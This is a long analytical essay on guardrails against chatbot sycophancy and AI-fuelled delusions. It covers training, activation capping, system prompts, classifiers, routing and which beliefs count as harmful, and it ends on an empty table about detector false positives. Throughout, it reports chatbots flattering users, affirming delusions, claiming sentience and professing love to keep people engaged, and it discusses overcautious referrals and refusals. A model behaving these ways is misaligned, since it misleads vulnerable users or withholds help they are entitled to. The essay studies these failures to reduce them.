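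Much of this depends on what OpenAI calls taxonomies, which are detailed guides that describe a certain kind of sensitive conversation and which replies are desirable or undesirable in it. For example, the taxonomy for emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment to the model. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work, some by writing ideal replies to difficult messages and others by rating replies from different models.

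A developer can use such material to train the model to imitate the ideal replies, and can also change the reward so that an answer that follows the guide scores higher than one that merely pleases the user. Changing the reward would address the bias towards agreement that Shapira and colleagues found in some reward scores.

A trained model can draw on everything in its context, so this kind of guardrail can respond to hints spread over many messages without a separate program to look for them. But it is expensive to build, and correcting a mistake means more training and testing. The goal is also somewhat unclear: when OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular replies were desirable, they agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time.

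Training can also leave gaps. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI had focused on acute self-harm, and it admitted that ChatGPT might treat this message as play or explore the idea with curiosity. It also admitted that parts of the safety training could degrade in long conversations, so that ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. Two months later, OpenAI reported over 95% reliability in difficult long conversations.

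Developers can also overcorrect. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training against sycophancy can make a model worse at revising its answers when it should. Such a model could keep disagreeing with a user who is right about a family dispute or a mathematical proof.

### The side effects of training for warmth

Developers want their models to sound warm, especially to people in distress. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether warmth affects accuracy. The researchers told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style while leaving the facts unchanged. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations and asked the models questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

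The original models got between 4 and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary of the research, gives the example of a user asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might describe coughing as "an interesting response".

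A developer could easily miss the damage, because the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. They also did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on knowledge.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether warmth was the cause by training three of the larger models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models made about as many errors as the originals, or fewer. Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, had an effect similar to that of warmth training, but weaker and less consistent.

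*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) disputes this explanation. The researchers rebuilt the training data as a larger set of 15,870 conversations and trained one version of each model on the original replies. This neutral training did about as much harm as warmth training, and sometimes more. One Llama model's mathematics score fell by 14 percentage points after neutral training but rose by two after warmth training. The researchers attribute the harm to the mismatch between casual chat logs and the factual questions in the tests.

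The two results conflict less than they appear to. Shi and colleagues trained small models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and small models may lose abilities more easily. Ibrahim and colleagues used larger models for their cold comparison, in which training on the same conversations with cold replies did little harm. However, cold replies are blunter than neutral ones, and that bluntness might improve accuracy enough to hide damage from the chat logs themselves. Training larger models on the unaltered replies would help show whether the logs cause such damage.

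The objection carries less weight for sycophancy. The three models that Shi and colleagues used already gave sycophantic answers in about 94 to 96% of test cases before any of this training, so warmth could hardly have made them worse. The researchers also tried matching the tone to the subject, with direct answers in mathematics, firm ones where users pushed false claims, and warm ones for emotional support. This raised the Llama model's share of non-sycophantic answers from 3.7 to 9.6%, a real improvement, though the model still gave sycophantic answers about 90% of the time.

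*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models trained on a less agreeable persona became safer while still sounding warmer than they had originally. But in an experiment on searching for information, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that a warm tone made participants more likely to agree with a chatbot's wrong answers, although only seven of them mentioned the tone. A developer who wants a chatbot to contradict a frightened person gently should therefore train it both to be gentle and to contradict. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

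### The model's internal activity

As a model writes, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations, which pass through dozens of layers of calculation. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some traits correspond roughly to directions in that space, so a developer can measure how far the activations have moved in one of those directions and push them back.

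The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how researchers find such a direction, called a persona vector. They start with a plain description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and use it to produce some replies that show the trait and others that do not. They average the activations for each group and subtract the second average from the first. Subtracting some of this vector from the activations while the model writes suppresses the trait. A developer can also use the vector just to measure the trait, without changing the model's activations.

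*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a project involving Anthropic, applied this approach to a model's whole character. The researchers had three openly available models play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and answer 240 questions in each. They took a model's average activations when it behaved normally, subtracted the average when it was fully in a role, and named the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. When they pushed models far away from the assistant end, the models often produced mystical, theatrical prose, which resembles the language that Morrin and colleagues noticed in press reports of delusions.

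Models drifted away from the assistant end without such a push. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns and found that models stayed in their usual range when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. Those are also common subjects in delusional conversations.

To limit the drift, the researchers used a method called activation capping, which despite its name sets a minimum. At each chosen layer, it replaces the activations h with

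h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, h·v is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If the model is at 7, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If it has drifted to 3, the minimum is −2, and the formula adds two units of v, which brings the model back to 5. The method therefore leaves the model alone until it drifts too far.

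Lu and colleagues set the minimum at the 25th percentile of positions in their recorded replies, which was close to the models' normal average. They applied it to eight of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, and the models did no worse overall on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But the prompts told the models to play a harmful character, so the result may not carry over to delusions.

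The evidence on delusions is a single case study, in which a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Without the cap, Qwen eventually called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", whereas with it Qwen hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. The researchers capped the model from the first message, so the study does not show whether a cap could correct a conversation that had already become delusional. Mehta and colleagues' analysis of real logs suggests that this would be harder, because a chatbot's earlier delusional messages strongly influence its next ones.

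A model's position on the axis is also a poor measure of whether its claims are true. When Lu and colleagues pushed models that had not yet had post-training towards the assistant end, the models more often described themselves with words such as "friendly" and "kind". Capping might therefore stop a chatbot from speaking like an oracle but leave it too ready to agree with users.

Internal methods need no retraining, and *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that they use far less computing power than further training. But only someone with access to the model's internals can use them. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) points out that they also depend on choices specific to each model, such as which layer to alter, and can make the model's writing less fluent or its reasoning worse. Lu and colleagues did not test any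 of the most advanced models or any model in a reasoning mode.

The right setting may depend on the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) found the axis in Qwen3-32B separately for each of 31 languages. On a scale where 1 means an identical direction, two separate estimates of the English axis scored 0.969 against each other. The Spanish axis scored 0.911 against the English one, and the Swahili axis scored only 0.378.

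In English, the model's normal state was above the minimum that Lu and colleagues had set, but in all 30 other languages it was below. A cap designed to catch unusual drift in English would therefore alter ordinary replies in Swahili, and would shift the model most in languages with little training text. However, Yoo and colleagues found that a strong push along the English axis reduced harmful replies about as much as a push along each language's own axis, so the direction may transfer between languages better than the threshold does.

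### Standing instructions

A developer can also put its rules in a system prompt, text that the model receives before the user's first message. The rules are then part of the context, so the model can apply them to anything else in the conversation. Changing them takes minutes and does not require retraining the model, though a long prompt adds a little to the cost of every reply.

People can read and criticise instructions more easily than training. When Anthropic gave its chatbot Claude a memory in 2025, it also told Claude to prevent users from becoming emotionally dependent on it. Critics found the instructions and objected that they listed harmless remarks such as "talking to you helps" as warning signs. A similar bias introduced in post-training might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

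Specific instructions seem to work better than general ones. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) simulated 4,200 conversations with six models, matching users who were distressed and deluded with users who were only distressed. The models recognised distress equally well in both groups but differed in whether they acted on it. Asking the models to assess the user's state, with explicit guidance about delusions, reduced harmful replies. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes a more mechanical method. A separate program scores how delusional the user's latest post is, and the researchers put that score into the model's instructions and told the model to respond accordingly.

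The evidence on how far instructions can reduce sycophancy is mixed. Naveed and Fain's instruction to put accuracy first made GPT-5.4-mini far more accurate under pressure. Shi and colleagues had much less success with older or smaller models. They tried eight system prompts, including one that explicitly warned against sycophancy. Even with the best of them, GPT-4o-mini gave sycophantic answers 89% of the time and the Llama model 77%.

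A model may also follow its instructions less closely as a conversation gets longer. Lu and colleagues cite earlier research in which models drifted from a character set by the system prompt within a few turns, because they gave the prompt less and less weight. A system prompt rule against affirming delusions could lose its effect in the same way over weeks of messages about a cosmic mission.

### Classifiers and routers

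A classifier labels or scores text, and the system acts if the result passes a threshold. The developer chooses what the classifier reads, which may be a single message, a draft reply or the full conversation history. Because the classifier does not take part in the conversation, flattery and role-play are less likely to affect its output.

OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies that go against its models' safety training, with stronger protection for minors and logged-out users. If the company detects a user planning to harm someone else, it sends the conversation to human reviewers, who can ban the account and may contact the police about an imminent threat. As of August 2025, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

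A router uses the label to choose which model replies. By October 2025, OpenAI was moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Routing lets a company keep a popular but riskier model available and still use a safer one for sensitive conversations. OpenAI had reason to want this, because users had protested when it tried to retire GPT-4o. Many of them also disliked the router, because they had chosen GPT-4o and a different model answered at the most personal moments.

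The safer model also takes over the existing conversation. If the earlier model has been telling the user for an hour that they are a chosen messenger, the safer model receives all of that as context. A router that switches models early avoids much of this problem, but it has less evidence to act on.

Checking every message with a second program uses computing power and can delay replies. Classifiers also make mistakes. OpenAI acknowledged that some content had got through because its classifier rated it as less serious than it was, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. Developers can adjust thresholds without retraining the chatbot, although a lower threshold will flag more harmless conversations.

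### The product around the model

Some guardrails don't require judging what the user believes. For example, OpenAI has ChatGPT suggest a break during very long sessions, based on a clock. This costs almost nothing and might help someone who has lost track of time, but a user in the middle of what feels like a revelation can dismiss the reminder.

Limiting the length of a conversation does more, because it removes text that influences the model. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed parts of real delusional conversations to newer models. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, rising to 41.1% when they also received the preceding 350 messages. Starting a new conversation would remove those messages, but it might also interrupt a novelist halfway through a book.

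If a chatbot's memory stores the "fact" that a user is a Breaker, the chatbot may continue the story in a new conversation. But memory can also protect people. OpenAI wants its models to respond properly when someone mentions suicide in one conversation and then opens another, which requires some information to carry over. A sensible design might keep signs of risk and drop the grand claims, if the system could reliably distinguish them. The replays in DelusionEval did not include memory, so they may underestimate the trouble it causes in real products.

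Age checks let a company give minors stronger protection without restricting everyone else. In August 2025, OpenAI announced parental controls that would give parents more insight into how their teenagers use ChatGPT. These measures depend on knowing the user's age. They are also poorly suited to protecting users from delusions, because protection that ends at 18 stops just as users enter the peak years for the onset of psychosis.

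### Embedded or added on?

A guardrail added through post-training is present in every product that uses the model. This matters because many people use a model through other companies' products, which connect to it through an application programming interface (API). These products may lack the instructions, filters and reminders in the developer's own app.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) compared ChatGPT with the API, using what OpenAI described as the same models. The study ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half through each route, with another AI playing a user who had conspiratorial, manic or pseudoscientific ideas. GPT-4o scored nearly twice as badly through the API on a combined measure of sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and reinforcement of delusions. It referred users to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. With GPT-5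 the gap was much smaller, and ChatGPT scored slightly worse.

GPT-4o may have relied on protection that OpenAI added in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 may have had more protection within the model itself, but the evidence for this is thin. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that Kirgis and colleagues reported no statistical test of the difference in sycophancy. Kirgis and colleagues also found that one API model's behaviour reversed completely within two months, so ChatGPT and the API may not have been running identical versions.

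Further training can also weaken an embedded guardrail. Ibrahim and colleagues used 1,617 rewritten conversations and two or three graphics processors to make most of their models more sycophantic, and a company building a companion app could do the same by accident. The models still refused harmful requests but became worse at resisting false beliefs, which is the protection that matters here. Anyone who runs an openly available model on their own computers can retrain it deliberately, or leave out the original developer's classifiers and instructions.

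Embedded guardrails have a wider reach, but developers have less control over them. Developers can read an instruction, and they can look up and change a classifier's threshold. Post-training spreads its effects over billions of numbers, and no single number encodes a rule such as "do not confirm that the user is a prophet", so developers have to infer what the model learned from how it behaves in tests. If a guardrail keeps interrupting novelists, a product team can relax an added-on filter for them in an afternoon, but it cannot easily switch off a habit trained into the model. Trying to train the habit away may also change something else in the model.

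Activation capping combines features of both approaches. It works inside the model, but a developer can adjust the minimum or turn it off, and it protects only products whose operators choose to apply it.

It therefore makes sense to build in behaviour that every product should have, such as declining to confirm that the software is a god. Decisions that depend on the user and the setting, such as whether an odd theory has become a warning sign, are better left to parts of the system that a developer can correct quickly.

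## Which beliefs should count as harmful?

Wherever a developer puts a guardrail, someone has to decide which beliefs it should guard against. A belief could count as harmful because it is false, because a psychiatrist would call it a delusion, because it leads to harm, or because the person acquired it in a way that bypassed their judgement. A belief often meets some of these standards but not others, as four imaginary users illustrate.

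A religious believer tells a chatbot that God answers her prayers. A novelist wants help making a fictional conspiracy convincing. An amateur mathematician says that an AI helped him prove a famous conjecture. Another user thinks that the AI she is talking to is conscious. Most people would want a guardrail to leave the believer and the novelist alone. They would disagree about the other two, and events in 2026 have made both cases harder.

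### False beliefs

Nearly everyone holds some harmless false beliefs, such as that bats are blind, so falsity is far too broad a standard for harm, even though it is the simplest one. A chatbot should correct these mistakes when they matter to the conversation, but users don't need protection from them.

The standard also leaves out harmful beliefs that are true. A man may be right that his colleagues dislike him, and a chatbot that helps him list the evidence every night can still make his life much worse.

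The standard gives no usable answer for someone who believes in prayer. Researchers have run trials in which strangers prayed for hospital patients, but few believers would accept that the results settle whether prayer works, and a chatbot has no better way to test it.

A novelist can fill pages with false statements without believing any of them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its chatbot to behave, distinguishes sincere assertions, which the speaker puts forward as true, from performative assertions, which both parties know are not the speaker's own view. Anthropic applies this distinction to Claude's statements, but it works for users' statements too. The line can blur over time, though, as it did for a user in Moore, Anthis and colleagues' chat logs who started out writing fiction.

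### Clinical delusions

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, describes delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. Its glossary adds that a delusion is a false belief based on incorrect inference about external reality, which the person holds firmly despite what almost everyone else believes and despite obvious proof to the contrary. The glossary excludes beliefs that other members of the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept, such as articles of religious faith.

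This exception protects the believer without requiring anyone to decide whether God exists. Psychiatrists are looking for signs of illness, and it is ordinary to learn a belief from one's parents and congregation, whether or not the belief is true.

The definition also shifts attention from what people believe to how they hold the belief. Psychiatrists have long recognised that a man can have delusional jealousy about a wife who really is unfaithful, if his certainty rests on something absurd. Similarly, the amateur mathematician is simply mistaken if he goes back to work on his proof when someone finds a gap in it. But if he takes every objection as evidence that mathematicians are plotting against him, he may be deluded even if the conjecture turns out to be true.

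The cultural exception becomes awkward when the belief comes from a product that talks with a huge number of people. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) mentions an analysis of 43 cases of "AI psychosis", in some of which users thought they were communicating with the universe or a higher power. A single user with that belief has no culture that shares it. If thousands of people got the same belief from the same chatbot and then found each other online, they would arguably form a subculture. Their belief might then no longer count as a delusion, even though its origin and effects hadn't changed.

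A chatbot is also poorly equipped to apply the definition. A psychiatrist can interview the patient, speak to relatives and see how the belief holds up over several weeks. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, tells them not to provide diagnoses. Some dangerous beliefs are not delusions. A chatbot might persuade someone that he can stop taking a medicine he needs, and he might change his mind as soon as a pharmacist explained the error.

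### Beliefs that lead to harm

Judging beliefs by the harm they lead to comes closer to what people care about than judging them by whether they are true. A religious believer's prayers do her no harm and may comfort her. They become dangerous if she decides to rely on them instead of her child's insulin, even though her general belief about God has hardly changed. An amateur mathematician could come to harm even if his proof is correct, for example by giving up his job and his sleep to work on it.

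However, the system has to predict future harm from one person's account. When Eugene Torres first asked ChatGPT about simulation theory, his questions probably looked much like those of thousands of people who were only curious.

A user's current distress is a poor guide to whether a belief will harm them. Mania often feels wonderful. OpenAI gives the example of a user who feels incredible after two nights without sleep, senses that universal truths are near, and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland the next day. This user is not distressed and has made hardly any claims that a system could check. Many accurate beliefs are distressing, such as the belief that one has a serious illness, so a chatbot that treated every distressing belief as harmful would shield people from bad news.

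### Beliefs formed by bypassing judgement

The last standard is how the person came to hold the belief. Anthropic defines manipulation as influencing someone's beliefs or actions by illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency". Claude may use evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not offer bribes or exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

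By this standard, a believer who learned her faith at church has nothing to worry about. But RAND notes that people can now confess to a chatbot Jesus. If such a chatbot told her that God wanted her to buy a subscription, it would exploit her faith, even if it taught her no new doctrine.

A developer can apply this standard to its own system without judging or diagnosing the user. It can read a transcript and see whether the chatbot praised an argument it had not checked, or declared its love to keep someone talking. It can also see whether the chatbot presented itself as sentient, as chatbots often did in those logs.

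But bypassing someone's judgement is hard to define precisely. Chandra and colleagues' ideal Bayesian reasons flawlessly but can still be misled, because the chatbot chooses which facts she hears. Anthropic's definition of deception covers this case, since it includes false impressions created through selective emphasis or technically true statements. A workable standard would therefore have to cover selecting facts to mislead someone as well as exploiting their weaknesses.

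It would still not cover someone who arrives with a delusion that formed elsewhere. If a user opens a conversation by saying that newsreaders can hear his thoughts, the chatbot has not yet influenced him, but it should avoid agreeing with him.

| User | Is the belief false? | Is it clinically delusional? | Does it lead to harm? | Did it bypass judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | There is no agreed test | No, because her religion shares it | Rarely, unless prayer replaces treatment | Not if she learned it from family and church |
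| Novelist | The plot is false, but she does not believe it | No | Unlikely, unless she starts to believe the plot | No |
| Amateur | Someone can check the proof | Only if he holds it against all evidence | Possibly, even if he is right | Yes, if the AI praised the proof without checking it |
| User who thinks the AI is conscious | Experts disagree | Unclear, since other people share it | It depends on what she does about it | Yes, if the AI's own claims of sentience persuaded her |

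### Checking the proof instead of the person

Amateurs have long sent mathematicians proofs of famous conjectures, and nearly all of these proofs have been wrong. Allan Brooks's supposed discovery was wrong too. Until recently, a chatbot that doubted such claims just because they were so grand would almost always have been right.

By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps made of polynomials that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

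A single map is enough to disprove this if it has a constant nonzero determinant but sends two different points to the same place, because no other map could then send that place back to both points. Anyone with algebra software can calculate the determinant and check where the two points go. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

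Suppose an unknown user had written a month earlier that an AI had helped him disprove a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to settle for more than 80 years. A guardrail triggered by grandiose claims would have steered him towards a doctor. Most such claims are presumably still wrong. If the share of correct ones had risen from one in 10,000 to one in 100 (invented numbers), a sceptic would still be right 99% of the time but would dismiss real discoveries much more often, and checking a claim like this one takes minutes.

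If a user claims to have proved a famous conjecture, the system should check the claim before it draws any conclusion about the user. It can ask for an exact statement, try small cases and look for the step where the argument fails. For a long proof, it can help translate the argument into Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. A person still has to confirm that the translated statement is the real conjecture, since Lean will also accept a proof of a trivial statement labelled with the conjecture's name. The check should happen outside the original conversation, because the chatbot may have spent weeks there calling the user a genius.

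Checking an amateur's proof treats him as a mathematician and gives him either a good reason for confidence or a specific line to fix. He may still need help even if the proof is correct, for example if he has not slept for days and thinks the proof shows that he should lead humanity. Checking is also much less useful for claims about a user's family or visions.

### The belief that an AI is conscious

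In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that LaMDA, a language model he had been testing, was conscious. He had been teaching it to meditate, according to RAND, and Google fired him. Lemoine knew far more about this technology than most users do, so ignorance cannot fully explain why people come to believe that a model is conscious.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, thinks developers should avoid encouraging the belief that AI is conscious. In a 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he argued that companies would soon be able to build systems that seem conscious but are not, and that they should not build them. He feared that many people would believe these systems were conscious and campaign for AI rights. He also argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026).

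Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that it is uncertain whether Claude might have some kind of consciousness or moral status, now or in the future, and that it cares about Claude's wellbeing, partly for Claude's own sake. Nolan (2026) reported this for Fortune in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, object to this humanising of an AI system and want Anthropic to tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law.

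A chatbot that followed Suleyman's view would tell the user plainly that it is not conscious. If Anthropic's view is right, a flat denial would express more certainty than anyone has, which Anthropic's honesty rules for Claude don't allow. It would also be very odd for a guardrail to flag a user for saying Claude might be conscious when Anthropic itself says the same.

Suleyman and Anthropic could still agree about much of what deluded users believe. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) observes that the AI often becomes the object of the delusion. The user may believe not only that the AI is conscious but that it has chosen her, that its makers hold it prisoner, or that it sends her signals through the radio. The system can plainly deny sending such signals while leaving open whether it is conscious.

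How the user came to think the AI is conscious also matters. Cochinescu (2026), in *Perceived AGI*, proposes that people see a mind in a chatbot because of cues such as a sense that time has passed since the last conversation, a consistent voice, a willingness to admit doubt and a special attachment to one user. A developer could add or remove these cues without changing the underlying model. Cochinescu reports no data from users, so this remains a prediction. If it is right, two chatbots built on the same model could seem conscious to very different degrees, and how conscious a chatbot seems would be poor evidence of whether it is conscious.

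Admitting doubt is one of Cochinescu's proposed cues, so training a chatbot to be honest about its uncertainty, as a guardrail, might have the awkward side effect of making it seem more like a person.

Cochinescu's condition for acceptable design is that users should still have the impression of a mind after they learn what produces it. This would rule out impressions that depend on concealment. But the condition is not enough on its own, since warnings did not fully protect the simulated users in Chandra and colleagues' study.

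### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company extended the Model Spec's section on self-harm in October 2025 to cover delusions and mania. Under the new text, models should affirm a user's feelings without affirming or escalating "any ungrounded belief that might lead to mental or emotional distress". The rule therefore covers only beliefs that both lack support and carry a risk.

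OpenAI gave the rule root authority, its highest level. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that neither users nor developers can override root rules, although they can change many of the models' defaults. For example, a user who asks the model for insults can expect to get them, but the model should still not confirm that newsreaders are listening to his thoughts, even if he asks it to.

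"Ungrounded" is broader than "false", and often a better word. An amateur's belief in his unchecked proof is ungrounded even if the proof later turns out to be right, so the model can withhold agreement without telling him he is wrong. Read literally, though, the rule could also apply to a religious believer who is upset that her prayers go unanswered. OpenAI presumably did not intend this, since the section is about delusions and mania, but the model has to infer that.

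OpenAI's examples show that the user's state matters as well as the belief. In one, a user says newsreaders can read his thoughts. OpenAI approves of a reply that calls this interesting and asks whether the newsreaders ever fail to mention what he is thinking. In another, a user says the same experience is becoming stressful, and OpenAI marks down the same reply because it ignores the distress. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, mostly accepts the replies OpenAI prefers but doubts that they are much better than the ones OpenAI rejects.

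OpenAI published a longer example in the same month, in which the model responds differently to two parts of a belief. A frightened user writes that aircraft are targeting him and stealing his thoughts. The model replies firmly that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts, but acknowledges that what he saw in the sky may still seem unexplained. This is sensible because the model has good grounds for rejecting the claim about thoughts but no information about what was flying over his house.

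Anthropic generally prefers to give Claude good judgement rather than strict rules. Claude may explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes the framework clear and the user can always ask what Claude thinks of tarot. By the same reasoning, it could help the believer understand a passage about prayer. It should take more care where a belief could do harm, as with alternative medicine. Anthropic also asks Claude to engage critically with speculative ideas instead of giving empty validation, which is good guidance for talking to the amateur.

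Anthropic acknowledges that judgement is less predictable than rules and harder to evaluate, and that rules make most sense where mistakes would be very serious. Some delusional spirals have ended in death, so by Anthropic's own reasoning there is a good case for a firm rule here. A critique in Lawfare criticises the constitution for giving Claude at least fourteen competing values to weigh, in no particular order. An outsider can easily test whether a model agrees that newsreaders can hear thoughts, but it is much harder to test whether the model has weighed someone's autonomy and wellbeing correctly.

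OpenAI has since moved somewhat closer to Anthropic's approach. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. In October it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including human agency and care, and added guidance on using judgement in unfamiliar situations, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI did not say in the announcements whether it kept the 2025 wording on ungrounded beliefs.

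### Autonomy and paternalism

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to interfere with what they do. On this view, an adult should be free to spend every evening discussing whether the universe is a simulation, and no company should decide whether their conclusions are healthy. Such judgments have been abused before. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and treated a zeal for reforming society as a symptom. A chatbot company has no licence to practise psychiatry, and even the clinicians OpenAI consulted often disagreed about which replies were good.

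Anthropic also argues that because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The problem would be worse for an AGI with a larger audience. The company also worries about what a model learns from protective rules. If Claude were taught always to recommend professional help when a conversation turned emotional, even when this did not serve the user, it might learn to care more about protecting itself from blame than about the person.

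Gentle methods can raise a similar objection. A commenter on *AI Induced Psychosis*, another LessWrong post, opposes training a general model to persuade users of its beliefs without their noticing that it disagrees with them. The commenter would prefer that the model state its beliefs openly, and that any therapist model be separate from the one that helps scientists. OpenAI's approved reply about the newsreaders invites the user to explore "both sides", although the model presumably has no doubt that newsreaders cannot read minds. The reply is not entirely candid, though it may be kind and may work better than blunt contradiction.

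Defenders of guardrails can reply that declining to agree with people does not interfere with them. Users may believe whatever they like about newsreaders, but that does not entitle them to software that agrees. A chatbot without guardrails is not neutral either, because its developer has already trained it on people's approval. Making it flatter users less leaves them freer to make up their own minds, so a concern for autonomy supports that guardrail.

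Mill also thought that when a danger is uncertain, others should warn people rather than stop them, unless they are children, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. This exception might well cover someone who has been awake for two nights and feels close to universal truths. But it is easy to abuse, since anyone who wants to overrule another person can claim that person is unfit to choose. The user who wants to fly to Iceland may be manic, or may just be excited about seeing the Northern Lights.

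Some people could decide in advance when a guardrail should apply to them. Using the digital advance statements that Morrin and colleagues proposed, someone with bipolar disorder could tell a chatbot while she is well not to help her book sudden trips after sleepless nights. The guardrail would then carry out her own decision. This would do little for people in a first psychotic episode, because they would have had no reason to write such a statement.

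Not everyone gives individual autonomy so much weight. The critique in Lawfare describes the constitution's emphasis on autonomy and self-determination as characteristic of Western, educated, rich and democratic societies. In a family that expects to make important decisions together, a chatbot that treats the user's judgement as final is also taking a side. Deferring to the family would be no more neutral, and would endanger a user whose relatives really are mistreating her.

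The objection that guardrails violate users' autonomy has little force against limits on what the system itself asserts. A chatbot can decline to call an amateur a genius without deciding whether he is ill. The objection is much stronger when a guardrail withholds ordinary help or brings in another person. A system should have much better evidence about someone than a strange belief before it refuses to look up their flights.

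## Can the system tell when a user is at risk?

A guardrail that treats some users differently from others needs a way to recognise danger from text. A detector can flag a harmless case, such as a novelist's invented conspiracy (a false positive), or miss a dangerous one (a false negative). Dangerous cases are so rare that even a good detector will be wrong about most of the people it flags.

### How much the detector reads

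A detector can examine one message from the user, one reply from the chatbot, a whole conversation, or several conversations together. Reading more gives it more evidence but takes more computation and delays the warning.

A single message is sometimes enough to show that a user is at risk, as when someone writes that newsreaders can hear his thoughts. More often it is ambiguous. For *Lost in Delusion*, two researchers with doctoral training in clinical psychology rated simulated users' messages without seeing the rest of the conversation, and flagged any belief that seemed unusual or disconnected from reality. Raters using that criterion could also flag a line of dialogue from a novel as a symptom.

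A single chatbot reply reveals more about the product than about the user. For example, if a chatbot tells a user that it loves them, the developer has a problem regardless of who the user is.

A whole conversation shows how a user's thinking changes. Someone might ask whether an idea is interesting, then whether it is new, and a week later which government agency to warn about it. Only the last message looks odd on its own, and it is much more worrying when read after the others.

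Signs of risk can also be spread across conversations. The user in OpenAI's example, who hasn't slept for two nights and wants a cheap flight to Iceland, could mention the sleepless nights in one conversation and ask about flights in another. If a detector checked only the second, the request would look like ordinary holiday planning.

OpenAI has built detectors for several of these levels. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes 25 classifiers, each of which is a question put to a language model. Some check an entire conversation for signs of loneliness, compulsive use or dependence. Others check one side's messages for something narrower, such as whether the chatbot calls the user by a pet name.

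### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week and 700 of them show signs of psychosis or mania, which matches OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%. A test that catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would find 630 and miss 70. It would also flag 9,993 of the other 999,300 users, so only about 6% of the 10,623 people it flags would show signs of psychosis or mania.

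The false alarms come from the rarity of at-risk users rather than a flaw in the test. Other users outnumber them by more than 1,400 to one, so even 1% of those other users is a large number of people. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where a highly accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones. With 800 million weekly users, roughly ChatGPT's audience in late 2025, a test that wrongly flags 1% of users who are not at risk would flag about eight million of them a week.

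A developer can require stronger evidence before the test flags a user. This table uses invented detection rates to illustrate the trade-offs of a stricter threshold for the same million users.

| Share of real cases caught | Share of others wrongly flagged | People found | People missed | People wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
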